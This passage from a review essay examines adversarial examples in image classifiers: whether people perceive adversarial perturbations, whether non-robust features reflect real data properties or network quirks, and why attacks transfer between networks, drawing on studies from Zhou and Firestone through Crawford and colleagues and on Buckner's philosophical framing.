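Firestone reads this experiment as showing that giving networks a human limitation, blurred input, narrowed an apparent difference between them and people. The follow-up experiments described below make the blur look less important, because they found no reliably strong benefit from it. The time limit may not be essential either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attacks also mislead people who have enough time to answer. In those cases, the perturbation may have changed what the image shows, so a network that changes its answer isn't clearly wrong.

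### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, limited people in another way, by giving them the network's labels to choose from. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling" images, artificial patterns that a network confidently classifies as objects. One is a round golden blob that AlexNet classifies as a bagel. Participants were told that a machine had labelled each picture, and they had to guess the label. The other three experiments used altered digits, photographs and 3D objects. In all, 1,800 people took part, and in each experiment at least 81% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

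In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to this way of counting. When people choose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, guessing produces one match on average, so two matches count as above chance. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the machine. They recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the network agreed.

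| Images and choice offered | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, match one of 8 to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
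| Altered handwritten digits, 9 choices | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but modest. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on as many as half the images. In the first of these experiments, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, and some of the rest looked like their label, including one that clearly resembled a chain-link fence.

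Dujmović and colleagues then varied the labels people could choose from. One fooling image is a fluorescent orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano. With random alternatives, people might pick "volcano" just because nothing else on the list is orange. So the researchers offered "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about equally well. Across ten such images, average agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The network had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

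They also made new static-like images with a gradient attack and asked people which of three images matched a label. People agreed with the network at chance level, and agreement was not significantly higher for any single image. Finally, they chose patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When people chose between competing labels, they picked the networks' answer slightly less often than expected by chance.

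These results rule out a general human ability to read adversarial images, but they don't show that people see nothing in them, because the researchers chose competing labels that resembled the image. A person who sees the orange curve but considers it weak evidence for a volcano would do badly on that test. Dujmović and colleagues themselves suggest that networks often rely on features "that humans can see but ignore", which is close to the weighting view. The disagreement is over whether a network that treats an orange curve as near-proof of a volcano categorises objects in a basically human way.

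Zhou and Firestone suggest why a classifier's answer to an adversarial image seems so strange. People distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing, as when a cloud resembles a dog, but a classifier can't express this distinction because it can only output the best label it has. This doesn't explain why the classifier is confident when another label fits just as well.

Fooling images also differ from the example that started the debate, an ordinary photograph altered too slightly for people to notice. They have no ordinary content for the adversarial signal to compete with, and nearly all the changes in these experiments were visible. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even when forced to choose. They suggested that this might be due to limits of the eye, in which case it would reveal little about how people recognise objects.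 Dujmović and colleagues replied that acuity can't be the main explanation, because one algorithm produced both images that people could match to their labels and images they couldn't. Networks also fail after changes that are easy to see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

### Two versions of one photograph

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested much smaller changes to photographs without a time limit. They first present Elsayed and colleagues' original data on briefly shown images, without rerunning the experiment. They also showed the cat and dog images to 50 new people with no time limit. Error rates were 13.5% on adversarial images and 8.9% on controls, so some of the original effect may have come from large perturbations hiding parts of the animal.

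In the main experiments, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each version had a different perturbation, with a budget of 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Both versions had the same visible content, so V cancels and the choice depends on w(P₁ − P₂) plus noise. If w is zero, people should choose each version half the time.

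| The two versions | Example of the question | Participants | Bias towards the networks' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to be more cat-like to networks, and the same cat perturbed to be less so | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
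| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average departure from 50%. The bias appeared for all four classes or pairs of classes in each experiment, and it grew with the budget.

Each comparison has a weakness that another avoids. A perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like merely by sharpening the image. The mirrored control keeps the statistics of the noise the same, but the unmirrored version looked more distorted, which might have influenced people's choices, though a separate check found that it didn't. When one version is perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", a general preference for sharper or more distorted images can't explain the result, because people's choices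 between the same two images depended on the question they were asked. However, this comparison requires an odd task, such as deciding which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat.

People made few errors when naming single images, even at a budget of 16, so the changes had not turned one object into another. Shuffling the data removed the effect, and a few unusual images did not account for it. Across images, human bias also correlated weakly (0.13 to 0.29) with the bias of a network that was not used to make the perturbations.

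Even a budget of 2, about the size of the change to the panda, gave a reliable bias. This doesn't mean that people can see the gibbon, because the two kinds of perturbation were made differently. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together and designed the perturbations to survive rotation, shifting and resizing, which favours patterns that don't depend on one network's quirks. Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda with a single step against one network.

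The effect was also tiny. In the experiment with two rival classes, people chose the answer the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials at a budget of 2. Each person answered 96 real questions, and chance alone would typically move a person's score by about 5 points, so a 2-point bias is visible only in the average over hundreds of people. The network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the favoured answer 85.3% of the time.

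The model from the start of this section gives a rough estimate of how much more weight the network gives the perturbation than people do. If the noise is bell-shaped, a score of 52% means that w(P₁ − P₂) is about 0.05 standard deviations of the noise, and a score of 85.3% means that it is about 1.05. The network's weight is therefore about 20 times as large as people's, relative to the noise. Inattention accounts for some of this gap, but even if half of people's answers were blind guesses, the ratio would still be about 10.

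The experiments therefore show that people and networks share some sensitivity, and that w is above zero for perturbations of this kind. They don't show that the two draw the boundaries between classes in similar places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* about images built with adversarially trained networks, which can also change what people see. A partial match between people and networks is enough to produce such effects.

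People may be responding to quite ordinary features of these perturbations, such as edges. In a further experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People judged the self-attention version more like the target class on 60% to 63% of trials. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the image with more edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. Because networks with very different designs produced the effect, Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

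### Fragments of visible features

If people respond a little to adversarial perturbations, the patterns in them may be parts of things people already recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) call this entanglement in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. A robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, while a non-robust one responds to the texture of its nose. The texture is a good sign of a dog, but an attacker can easily alter it, and it might look meaningless by itself. Alternatively, non-robust features might respond to patterns unrelated to the visible parts of a dog, such as accidents of how people collected the photographs.

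Springer and colleagues tested this by combining two methods from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on the relabelled adversarial images so that the networks would rely mainly on non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt with a robust model, in which only that model's features should predict the label. If non-robust patterns were separate from robust ones, the rebuilt images would lack the non-robust patterns, and the networks would do no better than chance.

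On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random wrong labels classified 21% to 23% of the rebuilt images correctly, against 10% for guessing. Some of this accuracy could come from leaked robust features. Training with fixed wrong labels rules this out, and accuracy was then only 11% to 14%. The result was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where networks trained with fixed wrong labels reached 22% to 24%, against 11% for guessing.

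This is fair evidence that some non-robust features accompany robust ones, but it leaves most of the accuracy on ordinary images unexplained. The ImageNet network trained with fixed labels classified 38% of ordinary test photographs correctly, well above its score on the rebuilt ones. The experiment also had no human participants, so it cannot show that the fragments mean anything to people.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked directly for visible shapes. They reasoned that a perturbation from one network contains a faint, incomplete shape hidden by noise that differs between networks. For each of 200 photographs, they attacked 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. If the noise is independent between networks, averaging over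 270 networks reduces it by a factor of √270, or about 16. A shape one-tenth as strong as the original noise would then be about 1.6 times as strong as the remaining noise.

Adversarial perturbations from a single network looked like noise, but averaging perturbations from several networks revealed outlines of sharks and frogs. People who saw only the averaged perturbations from one type of attack picked the class of the original photograph from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A separate network classified 56% of the averaged perturbations correctly, but performed at chance level on those from a single network.

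The shapes also contributed to the attack's effect. Averaged perturbations confined to the object's area lowered the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while those confined to the background lowered it only to between 61% and 69%. However, the perturbations in the object's area could contain patterns invisible to people as well as the visible outline.

These attacks did not aim at a particular wrong class, and the shape that people recognised was a negative of the original object. Subtracting some "frog" from an image of a frog makes it harder for a network to recognise, in a way that makes sense to people, but this doesn't explain why the network then labels the image "chameleon". Menn and colleagues found visible signs of a new class only in targeted attacks between similar classes, such as a larger, redder crest on a hen that the attack caused to be classified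 as a cock. When the attack aimed to have a car classified as a snake, the changes differed between networks and tended to cancel out when averaged.

Averaging also removes whatever is specific to one network, so the method can show that some human-like content exists but not how much of an ordinary perturbation it makes up. That share may be falling as networks become more accurate. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) found that attacks on more accurate ImageNet networks make larger, more noticeable changes, but that these changes are a poorer match for the features people use to recognise objects.

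### Unseen or outweighed

"People cannot perceive the feature" can mean that they don't notice any change, or that they notice it but cannot tell which class it favours. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested whether people notice a change. In its survey, 330 people looked at photographs of birds one at a time and said whether each had been altered. They did poorly at budgets of 1 and 2 out of 255, but identified most altered images at 4 and over 80% at 8. This suggests that many people could probably see a change at the larger budgets used by Veerabadran and colleagues. At a budget of 2, many probably could not, yet their choices still shifted slightly. Differences are easier to spot side by side, so a proper comparison would use the same people and images to test both whether they notice a change and whether it affects their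 choices.

A small average bias in people's responses has two possible explanations. People might register the whole perturbation but give it less weight than the network does, or they might respond normally to a few faint edges and be blind to the rest, which would include most of what drives the network. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could split each perturbation into parts, such as edges and the remainder, and measure how strongly each part affects people and networks. If the remainder strongly affects networks but never affects people, however many trials they complete, people do not perceive it in any useful sense.

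Another test would be to train people on perturbed photographs, with feedback on which class each perturbation favours, and then give them new ones. If they improved, that would show that the information reaches them and that they normally neglect it. Zhou and Firestone saw a hint of this with the static-like patterns, when people's agreement with the network rose over only eight trials, but those patterns were far stronger than an ordinary perturbation.

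Enlarging the perturbation or raising its contrast would test whether people are limited by their eyesight. If they could then name the class it favours, poor acuity would explain their failure on the original image. The panda example gives little support for this explanation, since Elsayed and colleagues note that people see no meaningful structure in its perturbation even when it is magnified. Tests of eyesight also cannot settle whether people would rely on these features in their own categories if they could recognise them, a question raised in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

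## Do non-robust features describe the world or only the network?

Whether people would want to use non-robust features if they could see them depends on what the features track. A faint speckle that helps a network recognise cats might come from the fur of real cats, from the cameras and websites that supplied one dataset's cat pictures, or from the way networks process any picture. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns predict the labels of new photographs, so at least some of them are more than accidents of one network. Their result doesn't settle how many adversarial examples use these patterns, or how much we can infer about the patterns' origin from successful prediction.

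### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine the work and published six comments in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters reproduced many of the results and that no attempt to do so failed. Two commenters who rebuilt the relabelling experiment were sceptical at first.

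One of them then found a way to make the experiment fail. An ordinary targeted attack picks up anything that points to the target class. If aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, an attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture bluer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one network without adding any such evidence. The method uses ten more networks of the same design, trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs from different random starting weights, and searches for the image x that minimises

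L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, t is the target label, y is the correct label and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term pulls f towards the target. The second has almost no gradient while the ten others are sure of the correct label, but it pushes back as soon as the perturbation starts to mislead them. The search therefore settles on changes to which only f responds.

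Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network outside the group of ten. As a second test, Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment, where success on the true labels comes from the invisible signal and success on the shifted labels comes from the visible rule.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after retraining, true labels | Accuracy after retraining, shifted labels |
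|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the attacked network almost every time but hardly affect other networks, and a network trained on them learns only the rule linking the images' visible content to their labels. So some adversarial examples exploit features of the data and others exploit quirks of a single network, and which kind a researcher finds depends on the attack.

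Engstrom and colleagues replied that the result supported their account. They had earlier found that the more often a set of perturbations transfers to a network design, the better that design learns from them, and Nakkiran's images fit the same trend. When the perturbations no longer transferred, networks could no longer learn from them, as one would expect if both transfer and learning depend on features that networks share.

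They also argued that the signal in standard perturbations cannot be a faint leak, because their networks had learned it in preference to the visible rule. Nakkiran's figures make that argument look weaker. Under the maximum norm, the network trained on standard perturbations followed the visible rule more often than the invisible signal, so which one a network mostly follows seems to depend on how the attack is set up. That network still scored 23.7%, far above the 2.5% scored by a network that had only the visible rule to learn.

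Nakkiran also built a dataset in which vulnerability arises without any fragile feature. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or 1, so a classifier that measures brightness withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Yet changes of 0.01 per pixel could make a ResNet18, trained on 10,000 of these images to 99.9% training accuracy, misclassify almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile later, as it memorised the mislabelled images, because fitting a "white" label on a black image among thousands of correctly labelled black ones forces the output to change sharply over tiny distances.

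### Leaks, mixtures and green backgrounds

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much leaked robust features contribute to the relabelling results. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. These features are weighted sums of pixels, so Goh could calculate exactly how robust they are to image changes of up to 0.25 in Euclidean distance. Goh then trained a classifier on the relabelled images using only those ten features and tested it on ordinary photographs.

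With random targets it reached 23.5% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is roughly what Ilyas and colleagues reported for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%. If we use that figure and count only accuracy above guessing, leaked robust features could explain about a quarter of the random-target result. They could explain more, because a deep robust network might supply better features than a linear one. With fixed targets the accuracy was 6.8%, which is below guessing, so the robust features there pointed to the wrong classes. The main evidence for useful non-robust features therefore still holds.

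In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh asked what such features might look like. For a weighted sum of pixels and a Euclidean budget ε, usefulness under attack has a simple form:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε/s

Here s is the standard deviation of the images along the feature's direction. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.3 and the budget is 0.25. If s is 1, an attack reduces the usefulness to 0.05. If s is 0.5, an attack reduces it to −0.2, so the feature is non-robust.

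Goh applied this to CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the images vary. Fine-grained patterns were less robust than coarse ones but also less useful, and no single direction was clearly both useful and fragile. Goh made a feature that was both by adding up all the fragile directions, each with the sign that favours the correct class. The 400 weak signals of Tsipras and colleagues add up to a strong one in much the same way. Goh also mixed a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one to build the hybrids that Ilyas and colleagues' definition fails to exclude. Goh left a better definition as an open problem.

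Another doubt, raised in a comment by Eric Wallace, is that the relabelling experiment may be a case of distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The network that produces the perturbations was trained on correct labels, so its outputs reflect some of what it learned from them. Wallace trained new networks on another network's mistakes, and on its predictions for images from an unrelated dataset, and they too learned something about the true classes.

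Engstrom and colleagues accept the description. They argue that because the two networks can have different designs, only features can pass between them, and that the second network can succeed on real photographs only if those features predict real labels. They give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It labels a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on this mistake learns that green means frog, which then helps it on the test set.

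The example supports their argument about distillation, but it also shows that a feature can predict a label without describing the object. A green background may predict frogs in a particular collection of photographs, but it isn't a property of frogs and wouldn't help identify a frog on a white tile. The features that pass between the networks could all be of this kind.

In their comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer pointed to networks that learn to classify images from the finest detail alone, which looks meaningless to people. A fixed filter can isolate that detail without relying on an attacked network, so the predictive patterns must be in the photographs themselves. This doesn't establish that adversarial perturbations use the same patterns.

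### Features that depend on the kind of training

If a feature belongs to the objects in a picture, then different ways of learning from pictures should all find it useful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, turned this thought into a test. They compared ordinary supervised training, which uses labels throughout, with three methods that learn a representation without labels:

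- Contrastive learning represents altered copies of one photograph similarly and different photographs differently.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a photograph and learns to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from an image.

They extracted "robust" and "non-robust" versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, by matching the activations of robust and standard classifiers, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained each method on each version. For the three label-free methods, they also trained a linear classifier on the finished representation to predict the classes, using the same altered images. The table gives each method's accuracy on ordinary test photographs as a share of its accuracy after training on natural photographs.

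| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88% | 91% | 88% | 65% |
| Contrastive | 79% | 43% | 78% | 7% |
| Masked image modelling | 90% | 31% | 69% | 13% |
| Diffusion | 83% | 51% | 86% | 14% |

Robust features help all four methods, while non-robust ones are much less useful without supervision. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network learns to associate it with a label.

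The comparison with a backdoor is only partly right, because non-robust features help to classify ordinary photographs. They gave a supervised network 91% of its usual accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Learning a backdoor's planted pattern would not help with this task, since the pattern is absent from ordinary photographs.

The low scores in the other rows are also compatible with non-robust features being real. Images in the non-robust set still show dogs and trucks, but their labels are unrelated to what they show. Training without labels favors representing the dog over preserving a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. For instance, a network trained to fill in hidden patches is rewarded for getting most of the pixels roughly right. A network trained this way on X-rays might miss a real hairline fracture. The linear classifier can't use anything the representation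 has dropped, so a low score shows only that the method discarded the signal.

The methods also did not discard all of it. A contrastive network in the same study classified 78.5% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly. If that is the right baseline, 43% of it is about 34% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

A further experiment in the revised version of the paper answers part of this objection. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the label-free networks, starting from random noise so that no visible dog would interfere with the signal. Trained on the set extracted from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A supervised network reached only 19%, even though it had the labels. A diffusion model reached 14%, and masked image modelling reached 10%, which is no better than guessing.

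This is better evidence that the features depend on the kind of training. But a pattern unrelated to the classes could hardly have taught any network to classify 60% of natural photographs correctly. The experiments support the claim that a network's training goal strongly affects which invisible patterns it can use, but they do not show that the patterns are unreal. The division between methods also isn't absolute. Attacks on the contrastive training goal lowered a contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a version that pushed the altered image's representation away from the original's lowered it to 33.2%.

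### Sorting adversarial examples one at a time

Nakkiran's result shows that blind spots exist, but it does not show how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford and colleagues estimated this in January 2026 by checking whether other networks notice each perturbation. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' output probabilities for the original image x and for the adversarial image x′, and calculated

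JS(x, x′) / average JS for natural images of the two classes

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. A value of 1 means that the four networks see as much difference between a cat and its adversarial version as between a real cat and a real dog. A value near 0 means that they see hardly any difference, and Crawford and colleagues then call the example an "adversarial bug". The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value below 0.10.

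| Attack budget (maximum norm) | Standard network | Network with sharpness-aware training | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On a standard network, most successes of the weakest attack seem to exploit blind spots, but almost none do when the attack can make changes of up to 8/255, a common limit in this research. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting blind spots takes smaller changes, but that attacks switch to non-robust features when larger changes are allowed.

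The measure itself may produce part of the trend. If a photograph already lies close to the attacked network's boundary between "cat" and "dog", a very small change to a feature that all five networks share could switch its label while barely changing the other four networks' probabilities. The measure would count that as a bug, so the share of true blind spots at 1/255 could be lower than 64%.

Other results make it more plausible that there are two separate weaknesses. The networks had trained on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images, so a feature they learned should survive such changes. When Crawford and colleagues made the same random changes to ordinary adversarial examples, 95.1% kept the target label. Of the examples made by Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% went back to the correct one.

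Sharpness-aware training, which trains a network to keep working well when its weights change slightly, also reduced only one of the two weaknesses. It more than halved the share of bugs at 1/255, but the average change needed to manipulate features that the other networks recognise stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, the same as for a standard network. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

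Crawford and colleagues also re-examined Ilyas and colleagues' "robustified" images. A network trained on such a set had only 2.0% accuracy under an attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the failures were not blind spots, since fewer than 10% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. The network had apparently learned non-robust features, although the images were supposed to lack them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a network's features depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset.

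The conference version of Li and colleagues' paper questioned whether real datasets contain robust features at all, because a network trained on robustified images kept 3.65% accuracy under strong attacks within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The revised version gives 18.93%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had found, and limits the claim to features that hold up under every kind of training. Adding random flips, crops and colour changes during training raised accuracy under attack from about 8% to 21%.

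Crawford and colleagues' measure separates what one training run happened to produce from what five runs share. But all five networks have the same design and learned from the same photographs, so if that design and those photographs together produce a misleading pattern, all five will respond to it, and the measure will count it as a feature of the data.

### Green, grue and lens flares

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this problem to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours after the date. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date and green afterwards) would need a date to define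 "green", so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of description.

W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped human perception to pick out similarities that helped our ancestors survive, so people have some reason to trust the groupings that seem natural to them. Non-robust features fall outside those groupings. But Quine also expected mature sciences to abandon the inborn sense of similarity wherever other groupings worked better. A feature's strangeness to people therefore doesn't prove that science should ignore it.

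Nakkiran makes a similar point about the definition of a feature. For any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust function that agrees with it on every image the dataset could contain and behaves differently everywhere else. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, every dataset then has useful non-robust features, so their existence is not evidence about any particular dataset. We cannot choose between the two functions from the data alone, just as we cannot choose between "green" and "grue" from the emeralds observed so far.

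Buckner argues that a predictive pattern people cannot see may be a real property that only a kind of perception unlike ours can detect. Many birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor, and may see striking colours in plumage that looks dull to people, because the feathers differ in ways that exist whether or not people can see them.

The other possibility is that non-robust features are useful artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph indicates the position and brightness of a light source, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had these auras nowhere else during that stay, so an aura perfectly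 predicted being in the forest, but medication could have prevented the aura without changing the forest.

Under this approach, scientists would treat Goh's two kinds of useful non-robust feature differently. The first kind mixes a robust signal with a fragile, useless one. Scientists would lose nothing by dropping the mixture, because the robust signal predicts at least as well by itself. The second kind is a sum of many faint but informative patterns. It contains no robust signal that could replace it, and Buckner thinks a mature science might want to keep it.

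### Predicting images from the same source

Suppose a speckle pattern predicts "cat" on CIFAR-10 test images. The cats themselves may produce the pattern, as with the feathers. It may instead come from how people collected, shrank and compressed the pictures, if cat pictures tended to come from different sources than truck pictures. Or it may arise, like the aura, when a certain kind of network processes something else in the scene.

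All three would pass Ilyas and colleagues' test. The test photographs are new to the network, but they come from the same collection as the training photographs, so any link between sources and classes is the same in both. In Goodman's terms, they are more emeralds examined before the date. CIFAR-10.1 is only a slightly harder test, because its makers tried to copy the way the original dataset was built.

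Other experiments changed the network and kept the same photographs. Engstrom and colleagues point to learning across network designs, Crawford and colleagues varied the random starting weights, and Li and colleagues varied the training goal. Buckner calls this strategy triangulation and recommends it because a pattern found by many different methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The contrastive features that a supervised network could barely use did badly by this standard. However, triangulation between networks cannot reveal an artefact of the dataset, because every network receives the same pictures.

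A suitable test would change the source of the pictures as well:

1. Train a standard network on photographs from one group of cameras and collections.
2. Use it to build the fixed-target relabelled set.
3. Train a network of a different design on that set alone.
4. Test this network on photographs of the same classes from cameras and collections that played no part in steps 1 to 3.
5. Compare its loss of accuracy with that of an ordinary network trained on the original photographs and correct labels.

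If the ordinary network fell from 95% to 85% and the relabelled one from 44% to 40%, the invisible features would have carried over to the new photographs about as well as the visible ones. If the relabelled network fell to 10%, its features would probably be specific to the first collection. But a blurrier camera could also cause a fall by losing detail that really comes from fur. The new cameras should therefore be at least as sharp as the old ones, and researchers should check whether a network trained on the new photographs shows the same pattern.

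Researchers could also test whether the network's features are useful beyond the original task by freezing them and using them to predict another fact about the same animals, such as their age or breed. A pattern in a frog's skin might help to tell one species from another, but a green background that only separates frogs from trucks probably would not.

Intervention would provide the most direct evidence, and Buckner considers it a good test of whether a feature is an artefact. If a feature supposedly tracks fur, researchers could photograph the same cat dry and wet, with two different cameras. The feature should change with the fur but stay much the same when only the camera changes. Buckner allows that some sciences may have to settle for a pattern that holds across many situations but that nobody can manipulate.

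What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares usually spoil a photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with them to suggest a dazzlingly bright future. Similarly, a program could safely rely on patterns peculiar to one phone's camera if it only sorted pictures from that phone, but not if it sorted pictures for a wildlife survey that replaces its cameras every few years.

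## Why adversarial examples transfer, and whether models share non-human representations

Under Buckner's triangulation, a pattern is more credible when many different networks find it. Adversarial examples seem to pass this test, because an image altered to fool one network often fools others not used to make it. Szegedy and colleagues reported this effect, called transfer, in 2013. Ilyas and colleagues note that it occurs between networks of different designs and between networks trained on separately drawn samples of data.

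The transfer of adversarial examples suggests that networks share a way of seeing that people lack. But Feather and colleagues found that networks mostly fail to recognise one another's late-stage metamers, which suggests the opposite. Both findings can be right, because an attack needs much less agreement between two networks to transfer than a metamer does.

### Learning from another network's adversarial examples

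Ilyas and colleagues trace transfer to the data. If photographs contain useful non-robust features, networks trained on similar photographs will tend to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature for one network will reverse it for others. Some designs should pick up a given network's features more readily than others do, and that network's adversarial examples should fool those designs more often. They tested this prediction as follows:

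1. Attack a standard ResNet-50 to build a fixed-target relabelled set.
2. Train networks of five designs on this set alone and measure their accuracy on ordinary test photographs.
3. Measure how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fool standard networks of the same five designs.

The designs that learned more in step 2 were also easier to fool in step 3. This is a fairly demanding test because the networks in step 2 trained only on adversarial images, while those in step 3 never trained on them.

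But the comparison covers only five designs, and if learning and transfer were unrelated, the two rankings would still match perfectly by chance once in 120 times. The designs also differ in how closely they resemble ResNet-50. A similar design might both learn from ResNet-50's errors and repeat them simply because the two process images alike, whether or not the features reflect anything in the world.

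### Other reasons for transfer

Two networks that computed the same function of the pixels would share every adversarial example, even if their internal representations differed. Networks trained on similar data for the same task learn similar functions, so we should expect some transfer. But training only makes networks agree on natural images, so their agreement on adversarial ones needs an explanation.

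Explaining transfer by similar functions is also compatible with most of what Ilyas and colleagues claim. They define a feature as a function of the input, so two networks can share a feature even if their activations look nothing alike. The explanation conflicts only with the stronger view that networks that share adversarial examples must also share internal representations.

Superposition could also make adversarial examples transfer. Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data constrain how a network packs its features. Networks trained on similar data then develop similar overlaps between features, which the same attack can exploit. In their synthetic networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar.

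Only the angles between features have to match, not the directions themselves. In these networks, the best attack is proportional to Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where Wₑ compresses the input and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions for the two classes. If a second network rotates everything by a matrix Q, its best attack is

(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qwₖ − Qwⱼ) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(wₖ − wⱼ) = Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

because QᵀQ is the identity for any rotation. The two networks have the same worst perturbation although no feature points the same way in both.

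These toy data contain no hidden evidence for the wrong class, so transfer alone cannot show that networks share informative features. The better evidence for such features is what the five designs learned from the perturbations.

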